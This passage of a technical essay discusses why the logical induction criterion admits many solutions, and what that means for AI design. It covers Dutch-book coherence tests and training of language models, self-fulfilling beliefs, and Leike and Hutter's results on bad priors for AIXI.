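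nostalgebraist himself left open the possibility that the criterion "+ (something else)" would pick out a promising class of algorithms. The difference between $12 and $6.6 trillion suggests that the extra condition would have to say which traders come first and how much weight each receives. It would also have to cover the time needed to compute a day's prices, since a low limit on a trader's winnings is of little use if the market takes a century to post its second list.

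## Whether the criterion can be changed to leave fewer solutions

A change to the logical induction criterion can rule out solutions only if it adds a demand, because dropping demands can only admit more. The hardest test for any change is the disagreement over whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, where Anna's price settles at 90 cents and Boris's at 10. Most proposed changes still allow both prices.

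### Prices that never change

Anna's limiting beliefs look ideal, since they are coherent and give every theorem probability 1, but if she could post them as prices on day 1 and never change them, she would not have a logical inductor. No program can compute these limits, so they fail the requirement that a market be computable, but they would fail the criterion even without that requirement.

In fact, no price list that stays the same every day can pass. If it prices some theorem below $1, a trader who buys one share of that theorem a day exploits it. It therefore has to price every theorem at exactly $1 from the start, including those the deductive process hasn't published yet. A second trader can exploit this. On day *n*, it sells one share of the equation

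1 + 1 + … + 1 = 1 + 1 + … + 1

with *n* ones on each side. It receives $1 for a promise that can cost it at most $1, so it never loses. The equation has 4*n* − 1 characters, and by day *n* the deductive process has published only theorems with proofs of at most *n* characters. On day 100, equations 26 to 100 are all too long to appear on the list or inside anything on it. Plausible worlds only have to respect "and", "or" and "not", so one of them makes all 75 of these equations false, and in that world the trader is $75 ahead. By day 1,000 it is $750 ahead in some plausible world, and its gains keep growing.

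A logical inductor's prices for these equations also approach $1, but the amounts by which they fall short of $1 must add up to infinity. Otherwise, the seller's possible losses would be limited.

Some readers found this result troubling, because the revisions are supposed to lead to the limiting beliefs. Demski called it puzzling but far from damning. He also described unpublished work, mostly by Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that constant beliefs can satisfy. He didn't define the criterion, but one natural candidate would count a trader's gains only in worlds that the deductive process never rules out. The trader who sells long equations would then gain nothing.

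The weaker criterion seems to add fewer solutions than one would expect. Some methods accept any deductive process and turn its published lists into prices. According to Demski, such a method meets the original criterion if it meets the weaker one for every deductive process. He was recalling this theorem from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions, so it is only weak evidence until someone publishes a proof. It is plausible, though, because constant prices that work for Peano arithmetic have the theorems built in, whereas a method that must work for every process can't have what each one will publish built in.

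### Success with every list of theorems

Demski thinks the 2016 paper should have required this kind of success. A method would then pass only if it produced a logical inductor for every deductive process it might be given. LIA passes because its construction works for every process. (Such a method differs from the universal inductors in Eisenstat's density proof, which assign probabilities to strings of 0s and 1s.)

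The rule excludes some markets. A program that ignores its input, generates the theorems of Peano arithmetic itself and runs LIA on them is a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. But if its input comes from a larger theory, with the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom, the program will keep pricing that axiom below $1 even after the axiom appears in the input. A trader can then exploit the program by buying one share of the axiom each day.

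Anna and Boris are harder to exclude. Boris holds his price at a target by adding the trader Vice to the firm, and Vice's losses are limited only while both answers remain possible. He can program Vice to stop trading once the published list settles the sentence. With a target of 0.1 or 0.9, Vice can have lost at most $27 by then, so the method meets the criterion with every deductive process. If the process never settles the sentence, the price still converges to the target. The new rule also allows Anna's million days of nonsense, because a method that meets the criterion still meets it after finitely many price lists are changed, whichever process it receives.

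### Traders with more time

A second way to strengthen the criterion is to include slower traders. Garrabrant and colleagues' construction works with any class of traders that a program can list.

Each larger class of traders rules out some markets. Suppose the sentence for day *n* says that digit number 2ⁿ of pi is a 7. As far as anyone knows, no program can predict these digits in time polynomial in *n*, so Anna can price each sentence at 10 cents. If traders may take exponential time, one of them can calculate each digit and buy only the true sentences. Anna's market then fails the criterion, but a market that also calculates the digits may meet it.

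Traders can't be given unlimited time, because no computable market withstands *all* computable traders. With enough time, a trader can run the market's own program, find today's price for the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents", and place a fixed order to buy or sell. A fixed order is continuous, so the continuity rule allows it. The trader gains at least 50 cents each time and exploits the market. Every computable market therefore loses to some trader slower than itself, so someone has to decide how much time traders may have.

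Larger classes of traders also leave the prices of independent sentences undetermined. Vice can join a firm made up of any traders a program can list, and the same arithmetic still limits its losses. Even if Anna and Boris both withstand every exponential-time trader, Anna's price for the consistency of Peano arithmetic can settle at 90 cents and Boris's at 10 cents.

### Simple traders first

In the discussion with nostalgebraist, Kosoy suggested ranking traders by simplicity, as Solomonoff's prior ranks hypotheses. A programmer chooses a universal machine, writes each trader as a time-limited program for that machine, and gives a program of *ℓ* bits the weight 1/2^ℓ. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. The earlier limit on winnings becomes 3 × 2^(ℓ+b) dollars for a trader with *ℓ* bits and a budget of *b* dollars, so a 20-bit trader with a budget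 of $1 can win at most about $6.3 million.

Making these limits part of the criterion would constrain the prices of independent sentences only slightly. Suppose the 20-bit trader spends its dollar on shares of an independent sentence A at price *p*. It gets 1/*p* shares, so it gains 1/*p* − 1 dollars in worlds where A is true. This gain stays under the limit as long as *p* is more than about one 6.3-millionth of a dollar, which is far below prices such as 10 or 90 cents.

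Vice could also break the new rule because its possible losses add to the firm's. With a target of 0.1 or 0.9, Vice's possible losses raise the limit on every trader's winnings from 3 × 2^(ℓ+b) to 30 × 2^(ℓ+b) dollars. To exclude Vice for this reason, the rule would have to allow a factor of 3 but not 30. That is hard to defend, because the choice of machine can change the limits far more. If one machine needs a 10-bit prefix to run another's programs, its limits can be 1,024 times as high.

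Kosoy asked whether different universal machines would lead to similar inductors and said she had no idea. Solomonoff's priors for different machines agree up to a constant factor. Time limits make a similar result harder to establish for traders, because translating a program from one machine to another changes how long it runs, so a trader that just meets the limit on one machine may exceed it on the other. Even on a single machine, ranking the traders doesn't determine which of several acceptable prices MarketMaker posts.

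### Believing a law from its instances

None of these changes addresses what seems wrong with Boris's belief. He becomes certain, for each length, that no derivation of that length leads to a contradiction, yet he stays 90% confident that some derivation does. A condition Gaifman proposed in 1964, number 13 on the list of wanted properties, rules this out by requiring that seeing every instance of a universal law lead to certainty about it. Anna and Boris would then both end up at $1.

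Logicians classify such statements by their form. A Π₁ sentence says that every number passes some test that a program can finish. Goldbach's conjecture and the consistency of Peano arithmetic are both Π₁. A Π₂ sentence says that for every number there is another such that the two together pass such a test. The twin prime conjecture is Π₂ because it says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes 2 apart.

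Gaifman's full condition covers sentences of every form. The probability that some number has a property must be the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to *n* has it. Mercier and colleagues prove that only one coherent set of probabilities for arithmetic meets this condition, the one that assigns 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one.

The proof goes up one level of sentences at a time. Take the sentence "some number fails the test". If it is true, Peano arithmetic can prove it by checking the number that fails, so it has probability 1. If it is false, Peano arithmetic refutes "one of the numbers up to *n* fails" for every *n*. Those sentences all have probability 0, so by Gaifman's condition the original does too. Its negation is a Π₁ sentence, which therefore gets 1 if true and 0 if false. The same step then settles sentences of the next form,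 and so on.

Gaifman's condition leaves only one solution, but no program can approach that solution's probabilities, even in the limit, because Tarski's theorem implies that no formula can define them. The condition is also easy to impose by accident, because Mercier and colleagues show that it follows from the natural assumption that every possible world contains exactly the ordinary whole numbers.

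### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

At a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Demski found that requiring certainty only about true Π₁ sentences is also too much. Their theorem, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2014), is that if a computable sequence of beliefs converges to certainty about every true Π₁ sentence and has some plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences.

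To see why, let S be a sentence about its own price: "On infinitely many days, my price is below 1 cent." S is Π₂ because it means that for every day, there is a later day on which the price of S is below 1 cent.

Suppose S is false. Then from some day on, say day 500, its price is always at least 1 cent. "After day 500, the price of S is always at least 1 cent" is therefore a true Π₁ sentence, and the reasoner's confidence in it approaches certainty. But it contradicts S, and the probabilities of two contradictory sentences can't add up to more than 1, so the price of S must approach zero. It therefore falls below 1 cent after day 500, which is impossible if the Π₁ sentence is true.

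So S is true. Its price is below 1 cent on infinitely many days, so if the price converges, its limit is at most 1 cent, and the reasoner ends up at least 99% confident that a true sentence is false. Replacing 1 cent with a millionth of a cent makes the sentence barely longer and the mistake far worse. The only part of coherence the argument uses is the rule about contradictory sentences.

If a program can approach a reasoner's beliefs, the reasoner must therefore either remain unsure of some true universal laws or become nearly certain of some falsehoods. Logical inductors remain unsure of some true laws. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the theorem to explain why their algorithm lacks property 13. On this evidence, the missing property is not a flaw in the algorithm.

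Mercier and colleagues also prove results about reasoners who give up Gaifman's condition and are certain only of theorems. There are then infinitely many coherent sets of probabilities that a program can approach in the limit. A simple way to construct one is to go through all sentences in order, accepting each unless it contradicts the theory together with the sentences already accepted. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the others 0. Starting with different sentences gives different sets, and any weighted average of them is also coherent. For example, one set could start by accepting the consistency of Peano arithmetic and another by rejecting it. Averaging the two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives Anna's probability for that sentence, and swapping the weights gives Boris's.

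A program can at best approach such probabilities in the limit. It can't even produce lower bounds that rise towards the right value for every sentence. A lower bound for "not A" gives an upper bound for A, so the program could use the two bounds to compute every probability to any desired accuracy, which is impossible.

Mercier and colleagues conclude that probabilities of this kind are useless to finite beings, because no one knows at any finite stage how close the calculation has come. They don't discuss logical induction, but a logical inductor's limiting beliefs are of this kind. Defenders of logical induction can answer that the criterion also governs the prices before the limit, although it sets no deadline for them. For future work, Mercier and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to "impossible worlds", which may contain contradictions the reasoner hasn't noticed. The plausible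 worlds of logical induction already work much like this.

### A rival whose solutions nearly agree

Kosoy has also developed her own standard, and any two methods that meet it must nearly agree. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) introduces it with a bet. A car passes with the number 7614829, and a friend offers 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. Nobody can factor it on the spot, but about one in 15.8 numbers of this size is prime. The number is also odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the probability that it is prime by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, giving about 24% (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%). The bet is therefore worth taking, even though the number turns out not to be prime (it is 271 × 28,099).

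The standard applies to a whole family of yes-or-no questions, with a probability distribution over the questions of each size *k*. An estimator is a program that reads a question *x* and returns a number *P*(*x*) in time polynomial in *k*. If the right answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the estimator's error is the average of (*P*(*x*) − answer)² over questions of size *k*. The estimator is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator *Q*,

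error of *P* ≤ error of *Q* + ε(*k*),

where ε(*k*) shrinks faster than 1/*k*, 1/*k*² and every other such power.

Squaring the error favors estimates that match how often the answer is yes. If a tenth of the answers are yes and no fast program can tell which, always answering 0.1 gives an average squared error of 0.09, while always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. Kosoy proves that optimal estimators behave like probabilities in several other ways. For example, they are calibrated under suitable conditions, and the estimates for two mutually exclusive events can be added to estimate the probability that either occurs.

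Two optimal estimators *P* and *Q* must nearly agree because their average is also a fast program. For any answer, the squared error of the average is the mean of the two squared errors minus a quarter of (*P* − *Q*)². Suppose both have an error of 0.2 and they always differ by 0.3. Their average then has an error of 0.2 − 0.09/4, or 0.1775, so neither was optimal. In general, the mean squared difference between two optimal estimators is at most about four times ε(*k*), which shrinks to zero.

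This argument fails for logical inductors, because the average of two logical inductors may not be one. Kosoy also limits the reasoner's own running time, which excludes Boris if he slowly calculates remote digits of pi while Anna says 10%.

The agreement holds only on average, so the two estimators may differ on rare questions. It holds only for large *k*, and an estimator can return nonsense for every size up to a million and still be optimal, so nostalgebraist's objection applies here too. Someone also has to supply the distribution over questions. If the friend's numbers all came from multiplying two primes, the right probability that 7614829 is prime would be 0.

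Optimal estimators don't always exist, either. Suppose all questions of the same size have the same answer, and no fast program can compute it. "Always yes" and "always no" are both fast programs, and for each size one of them is perfect. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as both at every size, so it has to be nearly perfect, and by assumption no fast program is. The six-digit codes caused a similar problem for logical induction, because a very simple program could be right by luck there too.

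Kosoy gets around this in two ways, both using a somewhat looser definition that requires the excess error to be small only on average over a wide range of time budgets. The first gives the estimator advice for each question size and time budget, namely the best short program for the task. An optimal estimator then exists for every family of questions, but finding the advice may take a huge amount of computation or be impossible.

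The second works without advice if a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers. For example, a program can multiply two random primes and output the product, with the question being whether the smaller prime ends in 3. The program can read the answer from the primes, but anyone who sees only the product has to factor it. The estimator generates many such examples, runs every short program on them and uses the one with the smallest error. With a million steps allowed for each run, it tests about a million programs, each up to 19 bits long, on 130,321 examples. That takes more than 10¹⁷ steps, so the method is fast only in the theoretical sense.

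The standard offers more than logical induction in one respect. When two optimal estimators answer a question on the assumption that some condition holds, and it is hard enough to tell when the condition fails, the estimators nearly agree even on cases where the condition is false. Garrabrant and colleagues give no comparable guarantee for impossible suppositions.

But Kosoy gets near-uniqueness partly by leaving out the questions on which logical inductors disagree forever. Her standard covers a bet on whether 7614829 is prime, because a calculation of known length settles it. Nobody knows how long a bet on whether odd perfect numbers exist would take to settle, or whether it ever would, and she doubts that such sentences have meaningful probabilities. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is a question of the same kind, so her standard can't be used to judge Anna and Boris.

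## What a standard with many solutions can do for AI design

No known change to the logical induction criterion leaves a single computable solution, so AI designers who use it must work with a standard that many systems meet. They might use it to show that certain demands are compatible, or use it as an assumption in theorems about agents, a test for finished systems, or a training objective. Having many solutions doesn't weaken a proof of compatibility, but it causes problems in training.

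### Showing that demands are compatible

One example is enough to show that a system can meet several demands together, and LIA is such an example. A designer may want a system that has computable probabilities and learns accurate beliefs about them without falling into the liar paradox. LIA does all this in the long run, so no theorem can rule the combination out. The existence of other logical inductors doesn't weaken this conclusion.

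Such examples are useful because attractive proposals can fail on a basic requirement. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and others proposed a method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, and Sawin and Demski showed the same year that no program can even approximate it.

LIA is proof that the criterion's demands can all be met together, but only by systems with no deadline. The same demands might still conflict in a system that has to answer by a set time, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

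### Theorems about every logical inductor

A theorem that assumes only the logical induction criterion applies to every system that meets it. If a theorist proves that all agents whose beliefs form a logical inductor avoid some mistake, engineers can build any such agent without redoing the proof. Because many different systems can meet the criterion, the theorem covers more designs than one about a single algorithm.

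Levine suggests using logical inductors in AI agents that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Until an agent finds a proof of what its opponent will do, it could rely on the probability a logical inductor assigns to "the opponent cooperates".

Levine proposes this without proving anything about such agents, but one case follows from the 2016 results. Suppose the agent meets a new opponent every day, a fast program can write down the sentence for each meeting, and Peano arithmetic proves all of these sentences. Then every logical inductor's price for the day's sentence approaches $1, even if the proofs are far too long for the agent to find.

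As usual, this holds only from some unknown day on. A theorem about all logical inductors is also limited to properties that even the least helpful of them has. Suppose two copies of an agent meet, and each cooperates if its price for the other's cooperation is above 50 cents. The sentence "the other copy cooperates" then amounts to "my price is above 50 cents", and the criterion allows a price near $0 as well as one near $1. One pair of copies may defect every day while another pair cooperates every day, so we can't predict what either pair will do from a theorem that covers both.

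### Why no record of prices can settle the matter

An engineer can't tell from 1,000 days of a system's price lists alone whether the system meets the criterion. One program could post those lists and then post LIA's prices from day 1,001 on. It would be a logical inductor, because replacing finitely many of LIA's price lists never changes whether the criterion holds. Another program could post the same lists and then price "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. It would not be a logical inductor, because some trader would exploit it.

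Both programs fit the record perfectly, so the record can neither prove nor refute that the system meets the criterion. The same is true of a record of a million days, whether its prices are excellent or terrible.

An engineer can sometimes learn more from how a system works than from its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that LIA meets the criterion by reasoning about its code. Similar reasoning usually shows that a language model fails it. If the model's weights and thinking time never change, its price list is in effect the same every day, and no constant price list can meet the criterion. All such models fail, good and bad alike, so this result doesn't help an engineer choose among them.

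Testers therefore need a finite substitute. The obvious one is the classical Dutch book, applied to a limited list of questions.

### Betting against language models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a bettor could be sure of winning from 15 language models. They treated each probability a model gave as a price. If *pᵢ* is the model's probability for event *i* and *bᵢ* is the bettor's stake on it (negative for a bet against it), the bettor's profit is the sum over all events of

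*bᵢ* × (1 − *pᵢ*) if event *i* happens, and −*bᵢ* × *pᵢ* if it doesn't.

The absolute values of the stakes may total at most $1. A computer searches for the stakes with the highest worst-case profit, which is the guaranteed profit. This profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can stake a third of a dollar on each of the separate ranges and a third against the combined range, which guarantees a profit of a third of the difference, or about 1.1 cents. This profit also measures how far the model's probabilities are from coherence. Changing each of the three by about 0.011 would make them coherent, and no smaller maximum change would.

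The main test used 100 cases, each a stock on a particular date. Each model received the previous 60 daily returns and answered 14 related questions about the next day, answering each one in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

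Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the user added irrelevant remarks, such as that a phone battery was at 70%. The most damaging remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Averaging repeated answers helped little, since 95% of the answers were the same all five times. But the profit almost disappeared when the model saw all 14 questions at once instead of one at a time.

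Testers can run this kind of test without knowing how events turn out, so they can apply it to forecasts for the distant future. The average guaranteed profit was about 0.8 cents per dollar for returns ten years ahead.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested forecasts about politics, economics and other news with ten checks. One requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires the probability of "A and B" to equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check more than half the time. A pair of forecasts failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to a statement and 60% to its negation.

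How well the checks predicted accuracy varied widely. Across the models, violations of the check on conditional probabilities correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the models that violated it more tended to forecast slightly better.

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to make them consistent with each other. This made the answers more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but it didn't reliably improve results on the other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts. They point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. Someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% would likewise pass Andrews and Sarkar's test, because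 those beliefs are perfectly coherent.

Testers also have to choose relationships that the system can reasonably be expected to see. Someone who has multiplied two large primes could win money from any model that can't factor the product, which would show only that the model lacked a fact. This is an old problem with Dutch books, and Andrews and Sarkar avoid it by using ranges of returns that overlap in obvious ways. Their test is a good way to find contradictions, but its scores have no bearing on whether a system meets the logical induction criterion.

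### Training a model against a bettor

A test that produces a number can also serve as a training objective. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) trained language models to reduce the profit a bettor could guarantee. The paper cites logical induction as a forerunner but uses a much smaller class of bettors, who can combine at most *k* statements in a bet. With *k* = 2, they can bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats, such as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. With *k* = 3, they can also bet on inferences such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, so A is taller than C". For any fixed *k*, a program can check all such bets reasonably quickly, but nobody knows a fast general method for checking full coherence.

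Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training produces contradictions between formats even when it works perfectly. Suppose two authors write equally often, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. The first writes 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 in formal text and 0.4 in informal text. If a share pays $1 when the claim is true, a bettor can buy one at 40 cents, sell one at 60 cents, and keep 20 cents whether the claim is true or not. More data won't remove the contradiction, because the model already predicts the texts perfectly.

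One could object that style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that the way a user chooses to phrase a question is no evidence about the answer. This reply is convincing for most factual questions, though it depends on someone declaring in advance which phrasings mean the same thing.

The first training experiment used a version of the model Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. A control group learned only to answer factual questions. A second group also received a penalty equal to the profit of the best two-statement bettor. On new statements, the typical profit from negation bets was 0.331 per dollar in the control group and 0.003 in the penalised group. But two of the four penalised runs became useless. Dragonevskiy found that a model could fail this way by giving every statement a probability of about 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed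 with one another but not with the facts.

In both cases the models had solved the problem they were given. Many sets of beliefs give the bettor nothing to exploit, and the penalty is the same for all of them. An abstract criterion can leave open which of them to choose, but training always produces one particular model, which could end up with any of these sets.

In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a penalty for inaccuracy: the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 or 0) for statements with known answers. Eight of ten runs then met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and the models answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% in the control group. A later experiment with the inaccuracy penalty alone showed which effects came from which penalty.

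| Training | Median profit from negation bets | Mean profit from bets between formats |
|---|---|---|
| facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| facts and inaccuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| facts, inaccuracy penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The bettor produced all of the improvement between formats. On negations, the inaccuracy penalty alone cut the profit by a factor of about 2.4, and adding the bettor cut the remaining profit by a factor of about 80. The inaccuracy penalty kept most models from drifting away from the facts. It selects coherent beliefs that also match known answers.

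A small neural network learned to find profitable bets by itself, and the share of its money placed on genuine ones rose from about half to about 75% by the end. The method also worked on a second kind of model, Phi-3.5. On a 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs collapsed, but four later runs with different settings did not. The original 7-billion-parameter model was almost completely confident about nearly everything, so part of its apparent coherence came from that confidence.

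The training statements all came from a few templates, and nobody has yet shown that the effect carries over to free text. Dragonevskiy also stresses that the bettor can't remove factual errors, since someone who consistently believes that the earth is flat loses no money to the bettor. A trained model also doesn't become a logical inductor, because its bettors consider only a few statements at once and don't bet over time.

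### When confidence decides success

Checking beliefs against known facts can't always select the right solution, because sometimes the facts depend on the beliefs. Suppose a robot has to jump a gap once a day. If it assigns success a probability above one half, it runs up at full speed and clears the gap 90% of the time. Otherwise it slows down and clears the gap 10% of the time. No fast program can predict which days will be the exceptions.

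A robot that gives success a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1 are both right about their chances if, in 1,000 days, the first succeeds about 900 times and the second about 100 times. A trader who bets on either robot's jumps can't make money, because the price of a share, 90 cents for the first robot and 10 cents for the second, equals what it is worth on average. The criterion therefore permits both beliefs, much as it permits several prices for some sentences about their own price.

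Scoring the robots by accuracy doesn't separate them either. The average squared error is

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

for the confident robot and

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

for the other. The pessimistic robot won't find its mistake by collecting more data, because it never makes a jump at full speed. In LIA, the order and weights of the traders can decide which of the two beliefs the robot ends up with.

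A standard that counts rewards can do better. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of bounded inductive rationality does so if the robot can choose its run-up directly. The robot would then have to test the advice to run at full speed, and after enough tests it could no longer reject that advice.

Logic determines the outcome in a similar case, involving programs that rely on proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. When DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, the copy cooperates only if the same search succeeds, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

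Martin Löb's theorem rules out defection if the search is long enough. Its basic version states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. Let S be "both programs cooperate", and suppose for simplicity that the search has no limit. Peano arithmetic can verify that if a proof of S exists, both programs will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a proof of S exists, so both programs cooperate. No similar result forces a logical inductor's price towards $1 in the corresponding case.

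In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), two identical agents that predict with a Solomonoff-style prior play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. They either cooperate from some round on or defect from the first round on, depending partly on the probabilities in their shared prior.

### A prior that prevents an agent from learning

AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It starts with a Solomonoff-style prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can compute which actions it would choose, but theorists use it as a model of perfect intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes it as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

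AIXI inherits the choice of universal machine from Solomonoff's prior. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, defenders of the prior argue that the differences between machines disappear as data accumulate. This is reasonable for prediction, since a bad machine adds only a limited number of errors. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such limit exists for an agent that acts.

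For any computable rule of conduct and any number ε above 0, they construct a prior under which AIXI follows the rule as long as it expects the rule to earn more than ε, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. They start with an ordinary universal prior and add an environment that behaves as that prior predicts until the agent breaks the rule, after which the reward is always 0. The new prior gives this punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2.

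If ε is 0.01, the punishing environment has about 99% of the total weight. Breaking the rule can earn a reward only if the agent is not in that environment, so the expected reward for breaking it is at most about 0.0099. The expected reward for following the rule is more than 0.01, so AIXI follows it. As long as AIXI follows the rule, the two hypotheses predict the same observations, so their weights never change.

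Suppose, for example, that AIXI earns 1 for every bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third bit right. The agent earns 1/3 on average and stays with the rule, although random guessing would earn 1/2. Its beliefs about its own future rewards still become accurate, just as the pessimistic robot's do. (If the agent cares only about the next reward, threats about later ones have no effect, and it does well at this task.)

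A second construction works for an agent that maximizes reward over a fixed number of steps. The machine first draws a random bit for each step, which determines whether it swaps the agent's two possible actions at that step. Every sequence of actions then has the same expected reward, so AIXI has no reason to prefer one to another.

These results also undermine the measure of intelligence. If one universal machine defines the agent and another defines the test, AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. With a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of machine.

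### Selecting a prior

One response is to look for a rule that excludes bad machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes counting the machines behind these constructions as unnatural, but this doesn't provide a general definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller had tried to find one in 2010 with a random walk between machines, in which a step is more likely if one machine can imitate the other with a short program. Stable long-run frequencies for this walk could have served as weights for the machines, but Müller proved that none exist.

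Another idea is to choose a reference machine and admit another machine only if each can imitate the other with short programs. This moves the choice to the reference machine, as Leike and Hutter point out, and it may also admit bad machines. With ε = 0.01, their bad machine can run all the reference machine's programs after a prefix of only 7 bits. The program that the reference machine needs to imitate the bad machine may also be short, because "do nothing" is a short rule of conduct and the program's length depends mainly on how long it takes to describe that rule and the reference machine.

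Mixing the priors from all universal machines doesn't avoid the choice of machine either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that the weighted mixtures of these priors are exactly the Solomonoff priors. Any mixture therefore equals the prior of some single machine, so choosing the weights is in effect choosing a machine.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one simple machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. That would make results comparable and keep the constants in them small. This convention is sensible for theorists who want to compare predictions, but agreement by itself doesn't make a prior safe to act on.

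### Making the choice matter less

The other response is to rely only on the properties that all solutions share, and to change the agent so that those properties are enough. Leike and Hutter discuss Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which adds periods of deliberate exploration. BayesExp's average performance approaches the best still possible from the situations it reaches, whichever universal machine is used.

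This standard has a serious problem, because it only requires an agent to do as well as is "still possible". An agent that explores its way into a trap, from which no action earns much, meets the standard by doing as well as anyone can in the trap. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, probably very harmful or dangerous. This may be acceptable for a robot at a small gap, but a designer wouldn't want an agent in charge of a power station to explore in this way.

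A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* rejects the search for one correct prior and proposes a learning phase instead. Human operators would override the agent's controls and make it try various actions, so it could learn that the threatened punishment doesn't follow. The commenter expects all universal priors to converge if this phase is long enough.

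No fixed length of learning phase works for all priors. Leike and Hutter's construction can also produce a prior that expects punishment only for actions after day 1,000, and a learning phase of 1,000 days won't correct that belief. Priors that expect the punishment later need longer phases, so the guarantee is pointwise, like those of logical induction. Operators who already know which actions are safe can still use the method to correct particular mistakes.

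Relying on shared properties works well for proving theorems about many systems at once, but it isn't enough for building a system. On any given day, logical inductors need not have any useful property in common, because the prices of each one up to that day can be replaced with nonsense and it will still meet the criterion. For the jumping robot, the criterion guarantees only the pessimist's success rate of about 10%. A designer who asks what all solutions share will at least notice how weak this guarantee is, and may be able to remove the cause. If the robot always runs up at full speed, whatever it believes, it succeeds 90% of the time, and every logical inductor's price for its success approaches 90 cents.

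If designers can't remove the cause of the multiple solutions, they need a rule for choosing among them, and the rule can't be based on accuracy alone. Suppose depositors react to a forecast of whether their bank will fail, so that it fails with probability 0.99 if the forecast is 99% and with probability 0.1 if the forecast is 10%. Each forecast matches the probability it produces, but the expected squared error is 0.0099 for the 99% forecast and 0.09 for the 10% forecast. A rule that minimizes this error would therefore pick the 99% forecast, which makes the bank almost certain to fail. To pick the 10% forecast, the rule has to take into account that people would rather the bank survived, and no standard for beliefs can supply that preference.
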